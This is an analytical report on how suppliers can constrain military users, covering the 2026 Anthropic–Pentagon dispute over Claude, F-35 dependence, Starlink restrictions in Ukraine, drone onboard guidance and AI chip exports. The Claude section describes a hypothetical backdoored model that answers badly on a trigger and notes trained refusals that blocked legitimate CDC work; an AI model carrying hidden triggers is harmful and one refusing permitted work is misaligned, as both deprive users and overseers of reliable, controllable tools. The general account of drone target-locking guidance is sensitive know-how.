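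That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

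On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* quotes Amodei's objection that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential.

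Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formally issued it on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and Trump's order on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second. Anthropic could therefore keep working for civilian agencies but could not take on new defence contracts.

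### How the model reaches the network

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the hosting. Lin wrote the order in August, drawing on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's business with governments.

Anthropic's part in each deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors, such as the software company Palantir, which hosts Claude inside secure military networks. Before anyone may use the model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

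Claude does not change once it is installed. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The new model goes through the same tests as the old one, so the Pentagon and its cloud provider decide whether to install it.

Anthropic also cannot see what military staff ask Claude. A monitoring program on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program cannot block anything. The contract bans the two uses, but if an officer broke the terms of use, Anthropic would have no technical means of noticing or preventing it.

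Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had an incentive to understate the company's control. But the Pentagon, which knows its own networks, offered no evidence against his account, and its lawyers even relied on his description of the testing. His account covers only national security systems. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 from its other customers in June because that model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners could reach.

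How much a stoppage would have disrupted the military depends on what Claude was doing. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot, added on top of existing software and unable to trigger a weapon. It mostly turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. Palantir also used it in Maven Smart System, a mission-control platform that the US military used in its campaign against Iran.

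### Four kinds of control

The government's filings and the judges' questions mixed together several things a developer might do to a customer. These actions require different kinds of access, and a classified network protects against only some of the actions.

| What the developer might do | What it would need | Is it possible on a classified network? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a running copy | A connection to the servers | No |
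| Change the model through an update | The customer's approval of a replacement | Only if the replacement passes the tests |
| Refuse to supply the next version | Nothing | Yes, but the old version keeps running |
| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Control of training before delivery | Yes, with no further contact |

**Stopping a running copy.** Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that this was "reasonably likely". His next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

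Anthropic made the same point about its lack of access in a 96-page filing in Washington on 22 April, which Newsday covered. Lin found that the government's record did not explain, even in outline, how the company could reach a deployed model. On the evidence in court, Anthropic clearly had the stronger argument.

Michael's point about the contract was better. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. An officer who followed the contract might lose valuable time waiting for an answer. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty whenever the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. This is a real problem, but it arises because the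 Pentagon is willing to keep its promise, since the software would respond with or without Anthropic's permission. The usual remedy for unacceptable terms is to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so.

**Changing the model through an update.** After giving up the claim about a switch, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally except in rare circumstances, such as when a particular place name appears, and then give bad answers. Testers cannot try every prompt, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out such a trick. Cutting the network off from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the customer's own staff bring the new model in.

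The attack would still need the Pentagon's cooperation, since the Pentagon could reject a new version and keep the one it had. Anthropic would also have to sabotage its own government. Lin saw no reason to suspect this and noted that many defence software suppliers could try the same thing with an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

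The Pentagon's conduct made that distrust hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Michael's memo also mentioned "drift", the possibility that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. An installed copy cannot drift, because Anthropic cannot add data to it. A later version might well be worse at some tasks, but the tests before approval are meant to catch this.

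A closed network does not protect the customer if Anthropic refuses to supply the next version of Claude. The existing copy would keep working but fall further behind newer models. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current Claude or the version the military would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then.

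Events that spring supported his point about the pace. In April, two months before it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model and gave government partners access to it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. Other government officials were trying to remove Anthropic's existing model at the time.

There is no sign that Anthropic threatened to withhold a model, and Amodei said in March that it would keep supplying the military for as long as it was allowed to. The government did threaten Anthropic. Trump promised "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, and Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act to try to force it to supply Claude on his terms. These threats make sense only if officials thought they still needed something from Anthropic,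 which for copies already installed would be support and new versions.

The Pentagon could also turn to competitors. OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed their own agreements with it in July 2025. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had signed a deal for classified networks. Until recently, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to operate on those networks.

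A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals are then built into the weights, so they work without a connection or a human decision at the time. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and not a government one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to resolve the problem. The episode shows that a model can hinder a government user without the developer intending it.

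Anthropic says it cannot technically enforce its ban on the two uses. The D.C. Circuit later relied on what it called the company's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. Both statements can be true, because training can make a model refuse an openly prohibited request, but the model has only the text it is given. A request to summarise one telephone call does not show whether the same office has submitted a million others. Trained refusals are therefore a crude way to enforce a policy on mass surveillance, and they can also obstruct some legitimate work.

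A refusal is easier to find than a hidden trick because it usually shows up the first time somebody makes the request. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it approves a model and reject the model if it finds too many. But it cannot test every task that may come up in a war, so an officer might discover a refusal at a bad moment. The government's factual case is stronger on this concern than on the other three.

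### From the switch to the black box

At the May hearing, Katsas asked the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He said the Pentagon would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling Claude "a fundamental black box".

This described the technology much better than Michael had, but it was a poor reason to exclude one company, because every large language model is unpredictable in this sense, including whatever OpenAI would install instead. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, returned to the issue of trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines". That argument applies specifically to Anthropic, since a company that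 has refused two uses may refuse a third. It also concerns future negotiations, which the Pentagon could have avoided by letting the contract end.

Lin ruled first, on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that this meant covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

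The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation. The opinion described the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas and Rao accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", and they did not dispute Lin's reading of the other statute. But they disagreed with her about retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not because of Anthropic's public statements.

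Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

The majority did identify something Anthropic can do on a classified network, but its definition is too broad, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *National Law Review* goes further and suggests that the government could now designate an online software supplier merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer merely because it can send updates. No court has yet applied the ruling that way. If one did, the government could exclude almost any supplier of a hosted service from federal work on that basis.

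On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

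### How long it takes to remove Claude

The government could stop using Claude at any time, and some civilian agencies did so almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The Department of Homeland Security blocked Claude with firewalls, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week.

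On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September. The military was still using Claude in operations against Iran that day in March, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to *Scientific American*. The host loads another set of weights and connects the software to it. A source close to Palantir called this "simple". That is plausible, but Palantir would also want customers to think its platform does not depend on any one model.

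A model replacing Claude needs security reviews and approvals before it can run on a classified network. Kahn says that at the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Staff then have to rework the systems around the model one at a time. The news site Defense One, quoted in *Security Management*, said this would include changes to the data that feeds the models and to real-time sharing with intelligence agencies, which also use Claude widely. Operators would also have to check again that the replacement worked as the military expected, according to Defense One. Before the designation, removing Anthropic from Pentagon systems was forecast to take at least three months.

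*Scientific American* expects retraining people to take longest, but gives no figure. Staff who have used Claude for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers to double-check, but a new model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worries that staff will at first check for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. Staff with the most elaborate Claude workflows have the most to relearn. The work can therefore still be worse than before even after a replacement is approved and running.

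| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Loading a different model | Minutes |
| Security reviews and approvals | Probably months |
| Removing Anthropic from Pentagon systems | At least three months |
| Retraining staff | Longest, with no figure |

The removal seems to have overrun its deadline. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) still described it as continuing on 26 September. Technical difficulty may not be the only reason, because Lin's injunction had blocked one of the two designations since March. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic. Newsday reported in April that it had, but the government later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

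Hegseth could have ordered a narrower removal that kept Claude wherever the Pentagon judged the risk acceptable. The D.C. Circuit accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system. Under a complete ban, staff don't have to decide which uses may continue, but they still have to find every system that contains Claude.

That search extends to contractors, who cannot use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a contract to which the ban applies. *National Law Review* asks whether this includes an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe, so Anthropic could lose customers who never put Claude on a military network. The company told the California court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

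The Pentagon was still subject to a developer's conditions after it changed suppliers. According to *Scientific American*, OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then added safeguards on surveillance after its staff and the public protested.

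## Weapons that depend on a supplier's updates or network

The Pentagon can keep running the copy of Claude it has, but it needs Anthropic for the next version. Countries that have bought the American F-35 fighter depend similarly on the Pentagon. They own the jets and can fly them without permission, but they get software, data and spare parts through a US-controlled programme. Ukraine's satellite-linked drones are more exposed, because they can lose contact with their pilots as soon as the network blocks them. Some newer drones carry a small AI model that steers the last part of the flight without any link.

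### What the F-35 gets from the United States

The F-35 is useful evidence about update channels because governments and auditors have described its dependence on a supplier in unusual detail. It is not a typical AI system, since a pilot flies it and most of its software is ordinary code.

F-35 ground crews use a logistics system called ALIS, which the programme is gradually replacing with a newer one, ODIN. According to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*, crews use the system to manage spare parts, plan missions and load software, and they download the aircraft's data into it after every mission. Losing it would make it harder for crews to track repairs and order parts, but would not switch off a jet in the air.

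Software releases determine which sensors and weapons the F-35 can use. The Pentagon stopped accepting upgraded F-35s in 2023 because their new software was not ready. When it resumed deliveries a year later, the jets could fly but were not yet fit for combat. Losey (2024), in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, reports that the Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, until the jets were combat-ready.

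According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, mission data files describe the threats a pilot may meet in a particular area, such as radars and surface-to-air missiles, and how to counter them. They also help the aircraft tell friend from foe. Crews load the file from a portable hard drive before take-off, according to Shephard Media's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens*. The jet therefore needs no connection in flight, but its threat information is only as recent as the last file loaded.

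Most of this work takes place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. When the US Air Force set up a unit there in 2016 to help partner countries, those countries had "no indigenous capability to create mission data", according to its director, quoted by the Air Force Reserve Command. Italy has since produced a file on its own, and *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* describes a joint British, Australian and Canadian squadron that develops and tests files. But both did the work at Eglin. If Washington closed the base to them, their specialists would lose access to the laboratories where each file is tested on real F-35 electronics, even though they would still have the skills to make the files.

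Israel is the main exception. Fakti's *Computer brain! F-35 software can be jailbroken like an iPhone* reports that Israel alone negotiated the right to install its own software on its F-35s, work outside ALIS and ODIN, and do its own heavy maintenance.

### The denial of a kill switch

In early 2025, as President Trump quarrelled with NATO allies, rumours spread that the United States had a switch that could remotely disable foreign F-35s. Portugal's defence minister and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, both said they might reconsider buying the jet, though Gizmodo notes that neither mentioned a switch.

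The Pentagon office that runs the programme responded on 18 March that "there is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reproduces the statement, which also said that agreements between the partners gave every operator what it needed to sustain and fly its aircraft. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin both had an interest in reassuring customers, but the defence chief of one customer, Belgium's General Frederik Vansina, had told a newspaper two weeks earlier that he had no indication of a remote switch. According to TWZ (2025), he also said that the aircraft relied on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating between the user countries.

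The denial is probably true, since no public evidence contradicts it. Even so, the United States might stop supplying a country it had fallen out with, because the agreements are only promises. It has little need for a remote switch when it can withhold parts and data.

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that the F-35 would still be better than other fighters even without software updates. He also said that its users could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone, meaning that they could get round the manufacturer's locks and install their own software, but he gave no details.

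His first claim is plausible for a while, since an opponent's aircraft and missiles don't improve overnight. The second is doubtful. Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, cites the security specialist Ken Munro, who points out that independent researchers can't buy an F-35 and search it for flaws, as they can with a phone. The aircraft also has more than 8 million lines of source code. A successful jailbreak would probably end official upgrades and would not supply spare parts.

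### How an F-35 fleet would degrade

Little would change in the first days after a cut-off, because crews would still have the current mission data, the installed software and any spare parts in storage.

Over the following months, the mission data would go out of date. If an enemy moved its missile batteries, the country's own intelligence services could still warn pilots before take-off. A new radar signal would be a bigger problem, because the aircraft might fail to recognise it or mistake it for something else. Meanwhile, parts would wear out, and crews would start taking working parts from some jets to keep others flying.

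Figures for the American F-35 fleet suggest how quickly a parts shortage could matter. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the share of time the jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The share for all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. The causes include a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, and manufacturers still cannot make enough of some key components. These declines happened without an embargo, so a country that lost its supplier would start with little to spare and could not easily buy the parts elsewhere.

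Over years, an F-35 fleet without updates would also lack the software needed for new weapons. Fakti reports that the aircraft would be grounded quickly without parts, while Business Standard describes a gradual decline. A gradual decline seems more likely, at least for part of a fleet. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts. It did so by taking parts from other aircraft, making its own and smuggling them in. The F-14 depended far less on software, though, so the F-35 might not last as long.

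A freeze on updates and parts can matter as much as a halt, even while the jets can still fly. Once their threat data is unreliable, an air force may have to keep them out of defended airspace, so they can no longer perform the mission that justified buying them. The supplier can easily target a single country by withholding its files and parts while still serving others. A freeze may also be hard to prove, since deliveries of F-35 parts and software often run late anyway.

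### What happened to Starlink in 2022

Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to a network of more than 11,000 satellites. SpaceX can see which dish is trying to connect, where it is and how fast it is moving, and can refuse service on any of those grounds. By May 2022, Starlink was the backbone of the Ukrainian military's communications, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*.

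Two incidents from that autumn are often confused. In one, Ukrainian drone boats lost their Starlink connections as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. He later corrected this, saying that Starlink already did not work there and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk has said the same. Mint instead reports that SpaceX introduced the limits around Crimea at about the time of the attempted attacks. The accounts differ on when the coverage ended, but in all of them the boats lacked it when they needed it.

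The other incident, if it happened, was a true shutdown. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine, during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022, and that at least 100 terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In both cases the limit applied to an area, so it affected every terminal there, whoever owned it.

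The limits on Starlink over occupied territory lasted until 2024, when the Biden administration negotiated their removal. Ukraine then began receiving Starshield, a military subscription sold under US government contracts. Ukraine's version uses the same satellites and receivers as the civilian Starlink service.

### A list of permitted terminals

Russia never had official access to Starlink, but its troops bought terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. By the end of 2025, the troops were fitting these terminals to attack drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*. Blocking service by area could not stop this without also cutting off the Ukrainians nearby.

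Ukraine and SpaceX dealt with the problem in two steps. First, SpaceX cut service to terminals moving above a certain speed, reported as between 72 and 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. Then, on 2 February 2026, the Ukrainian government approved a list of permitted terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a military platform, and civilians registered theirs through the government's Diia portal or at a public service centre. SpaceX disconnected all terminals that were not on the list.

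Russian military channels reported mass failures on the evening of 4 February, according to DroneXL (2026). OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, dates the formal Starlink cut-off to the next day. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, called it a disaster for the Russians and said assaults had stopped in many areas. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that Russian soldiers who had lost contact had killed 12 of their own side, but TWZ could not verify this (*Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*).

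Later assessments were more cautious. OSW found that the cut-off had contributed to worse Russian communications, but it also recorded Russian advances. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judged that Russia was already less able to hit distant supply routes but would probably keep attacking closer ones. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse, because Russian units still had radios and fibre-optic cables. Her view seems closest to the evidence, since most of the dramatic claims came from Ukrainian officials or from Russian bloggers calling for better equipment. Russia's own censor also slowed Telegram, a messaging app Russian troops relied on, from 10 February, so the effect of losing Starlink is hard to isolate after that date.

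The scheme made errors in both directions. Some Ukrainian military terminals lost service because their owners had not yet registered them. The list was updated only once a day at first, so a soldier who had just submitted a terminal might have to wait. Meanwhile, Russians tried to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register terminals for them, and one investigator thought they might be able to alter serial numbers. Ukraine could not tell from the list who was holding a terminal. The scheme was still far more selective than the US order against Claude Fable 5, because Ukraine could tell SpaceX which users to keep.

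### The speed limit on Starshield

Eight months later, Ukraine lost some of its own access. On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began losing their connections when moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour (100 miles an hour). Mint reports that drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) adds that some connections also failed for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour.

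The limit affected fast drones most. An interceptor held to 160 kilometres an hour cannot catch a jet-powered attack drone. Strike drones could still reach their targets but took longer. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of the most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed and that pilots attacked targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. A 200-kilometre flight takes about 38 minutes at 320 kilometres an hour and 75 minutes at 160, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot the drone down.

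Ukraine's defence ministry reported stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour on 24 October. The limit came back in the first half of November, mainly over Russian-occupied areas, and was still in place later that month.

Nobody has admitted giving the October order to limit service. Reuters, citing two American officials and a Western one, traced the order to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave it personally. Musk said the US government controlled Starshield, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decisions were up to SpaceX. An American official told Mint that the order had bypassed the Pentagon, and that service was partly restored only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. The three reports may all be true if somebody in the White House wanted the limit and Musk imposed it, but all rely on anonymous sources.

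Musk also said that Ukraine had broken the civilian service's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. Beskrestnov replied that this was physically impossible because civilian Starlink works only at speeds up to 70 to 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). Ukraine did use both services for military work before February, but that does not explain a limit on Starshield, since SpaceX had been replacing Starshield terminals whenever a unit reported one lost in a strike.

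In November SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions, only a technical issue. A fault that repeatedly begins at exactly 100 miles an hour would be odd, and President Zelensky said that his military had ruled out random errors. However, *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint, cites pilots who said they sometimes reached 125 miles an hour and sometimes lost the link at low speed. This irregularity leaves some room for a technical fault, but a deliberate limit is still the better explanation.

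Ukraine has substitutes, though none matches Starlink for routine missions. Drones can relay radio signals to one another, but the equipment is expensive and the video often lags. Mobile phone networks reach only some areas and are easier to jam. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, works even over Russia, and some of the munitions used against the Crimean bridge in November reportedly relied on it. But specialists must be present during missions, and Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили* reports that HiSKY cannot carry good live video. Many Ukrainian drones would also have to go back to the factory before they could use another network.

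A Ukrainian satellite network is years away. Telegraf reports that the developer HIMERA expects to need at least 100 satellites for continuous coverage and has launched one test satellite on a SpaceX rocket. In *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) describe other countries' militaries looking for alternatives.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

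A drone pilot needs the link most in the last few hundred metres, where it is also most likely to fail. Hills and buildings block radio signals as the drone descends, and armies place jammers near what they want to protect. A drone flying at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour would travel between 300 and 670 metres with nobody steering during one of October's 10-to-20-second interruptions.

Onboard guidance covers this gap. In a common design, the pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the video. A small neural network on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera image, many times a second. The software measures how far the object is from the centre of the image, and the flight controller turns the drone to re-centre it, repeating this until impact. The model's weights are stored on the drone, and the camera and processor run on its battery, so it keeps steering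 if somebody jams the link or cancels the subscription.

The simplest systems only follow whatever the pilot marked. Others can recognise a tank or a truck, which helps them find a target again after smoke has hidden it, and some can reportedly choose targets themselves.

A drone with onboard guidance must still get close enough to the target for its camera to lock on. If it loses its satellite link 100 kilometres away, it cannot do so unless it can also navigate by itself, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. Onboard guidance would therefore not have saved most of the drones that drifted and crashed in October.

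Several Russian drones use American processors. Ukrainian specialists have found Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers made for robots and cameras, in the Lancet attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a drone called the V2U contained a newer Jetson mounted on a Chinese circuit board. Ukraine has a reason to publicise such finds because it wants tighter sanctions, but others can examine the recovered modules. Export controls had not kept these parts out of Russia. A Jetson is smaller than a credit card, and distributors around the world sell it for civilian products.

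Even so, a manufacturer of such drones needs a steady supply of chips. A data centre can run its accelerators for years after a supplier stops selling, but an attack drone destroys its processor on its first successful mission. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a month and has 6,000 modules in stock has to find another source within six months or stop fitting them. It could switch to a different processor, but its engineers would then have to adapt and retest the software.

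The model also needs retraining. A model trained on pictures of ordinary tanks may miss one covered in nets and steel cages, or one standing in snow. To train a corrected version, developers need new footage of such targets and people to label it. Crews then load the new version onto the drones before launch, much as F-35 crews load mission data. But the models are small enough for a drone maker to retrain on its own computers, so no foreign supplier has to approve the new version. The enemy can make the old model less useful by changing how its vehicles look, but only gradually.

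### Time to stop

The F-35 times in this table are estimates, since no country has lost its supply. The Starlink entries are based on the events of 2026, and the drone entries follow from how the drones work.

| What the supplier withholds | First effect | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 mission data | Unreliable warnings about new threats | Months for defended airspace, sooner if the enemy changes its radars |
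| F-35 parts | Fewer jets fit to fly | Months to years, one jet after another |
| F-35 software releases | No new weapons or fixes | Years |
| Service to a Starlink terminal | The connection drops | Immediate once the block takes effect |
| Starshield above 160 km/h | Fast drones lose their pilots | Immediate above the limit, slower missions below it |
| The link to a drone already locked on its target | The pilot loses the video | The drone does not stop |
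| Processors for new drones | The factory uses up its stock | As long as the stock lasts, with no effect on finished drones |

The slow cuts would also take longer to reverse. Starshield's speeds recovered overnight in October, although the crashed drones were still lost. An F-35 fleet that had gone two years without parts would need many months of deliveries and repairs, even if the US government reversed its decision in a day.

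## Chips: export licences, proposed remote locks and China's substitutes

Refusing an export licence for AI chips prevents a sale, but chips already exported keep working. The US and Chinese governments have each held up Nvidia's sales to China since April 2025, and neither had a known way to switch off chips already in Chinese data centres. Some American researchers and lawmakers want future chips to include a way to do this.

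### Ten thousand chips without spares

An accelerator can run without its manufacturer's authorisation, so refusing an export licence has no immediate effect on an operator that owns its chips and has a copy of the model's weights. Over time the chips fail, at a rate we can roughly estimate from the logs of large training clusters.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs. It attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the exact size of the cluster as up to 16,384 chips. If each of those 220 interruptions meant a lost chip, Meta lost 1.34 per cent of its chips in 54 days, which is 9.1 per cent a year. (The percentages that Meta printed beside the counts imply 126 faulty GPUs and a rate of 8.2 per cent. The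 count of 148 is probably right, because only with it do the causes add up to 419.)

A newer Meta log gives a much lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU memory or computation caused 30 per cent of these interruptions. With eight chips to a server, that 30 per cent is equivalent to faults in about 3.2 per cent of the chips a year. Between the two logs, Meta had fixed some specific faults and become quicker to isolate malfunctioning chips.

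The table applies both rates to an operator that starts with 10,000 chips and can't buy any more.

| Time without spares | Chips left at 9% a year | Chips left at 3.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,100 | 9,680 |
| 3 years | 7,540 | 9,070 |
| 5 years | 6,240 | 8,500 |

The operator would also have to move working chips from damaged servers into others. A large model needs several chips working together, so one dead chip can put a whole server out of use. If 9 per cent of chips failed at random each year, only 47 per cent of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after one year. Moving the good chips would let the operator keep 1,137 of its original 1,250 servers full.

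Both rates probably overstate permanent losses, because an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died. Meta's software handled nearly all the Llama 3 interruptions automatically, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes the cluster of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that a third of the GPU error messages came from programs that tried to use memory they weren't allowed to access, and about 2 per cent from errors in the GPU memory itself. An operator with no spares would also keep using a slow or unreliable chip that Meta would throw out.

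These failure rates could be too low for old hardware, since chips may fail more often as they age. They also vary widely between clusters. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, whereas memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's newer log. Cui also estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. An operator that can't buy more chips has to set aside some of its working ones as spares.

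Better software could outweigh these losses for a long time. An estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski suggests that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, an operator that still had 91 per cent of its chips after a year could do about 2.6 times as much work as before. Its competitors, though, would have the same software and newer chips.

### The H20 and H200 licences

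Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within US export limits. The Commerce Department stopped its sale there anyway in April 2025, through an is-informed letter. Three months later the Trump administration let sales resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By August, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

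In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a more powerful chip, to China, and a Commerce Department rule followed in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Chinese buyers had to pass checks, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The United States charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

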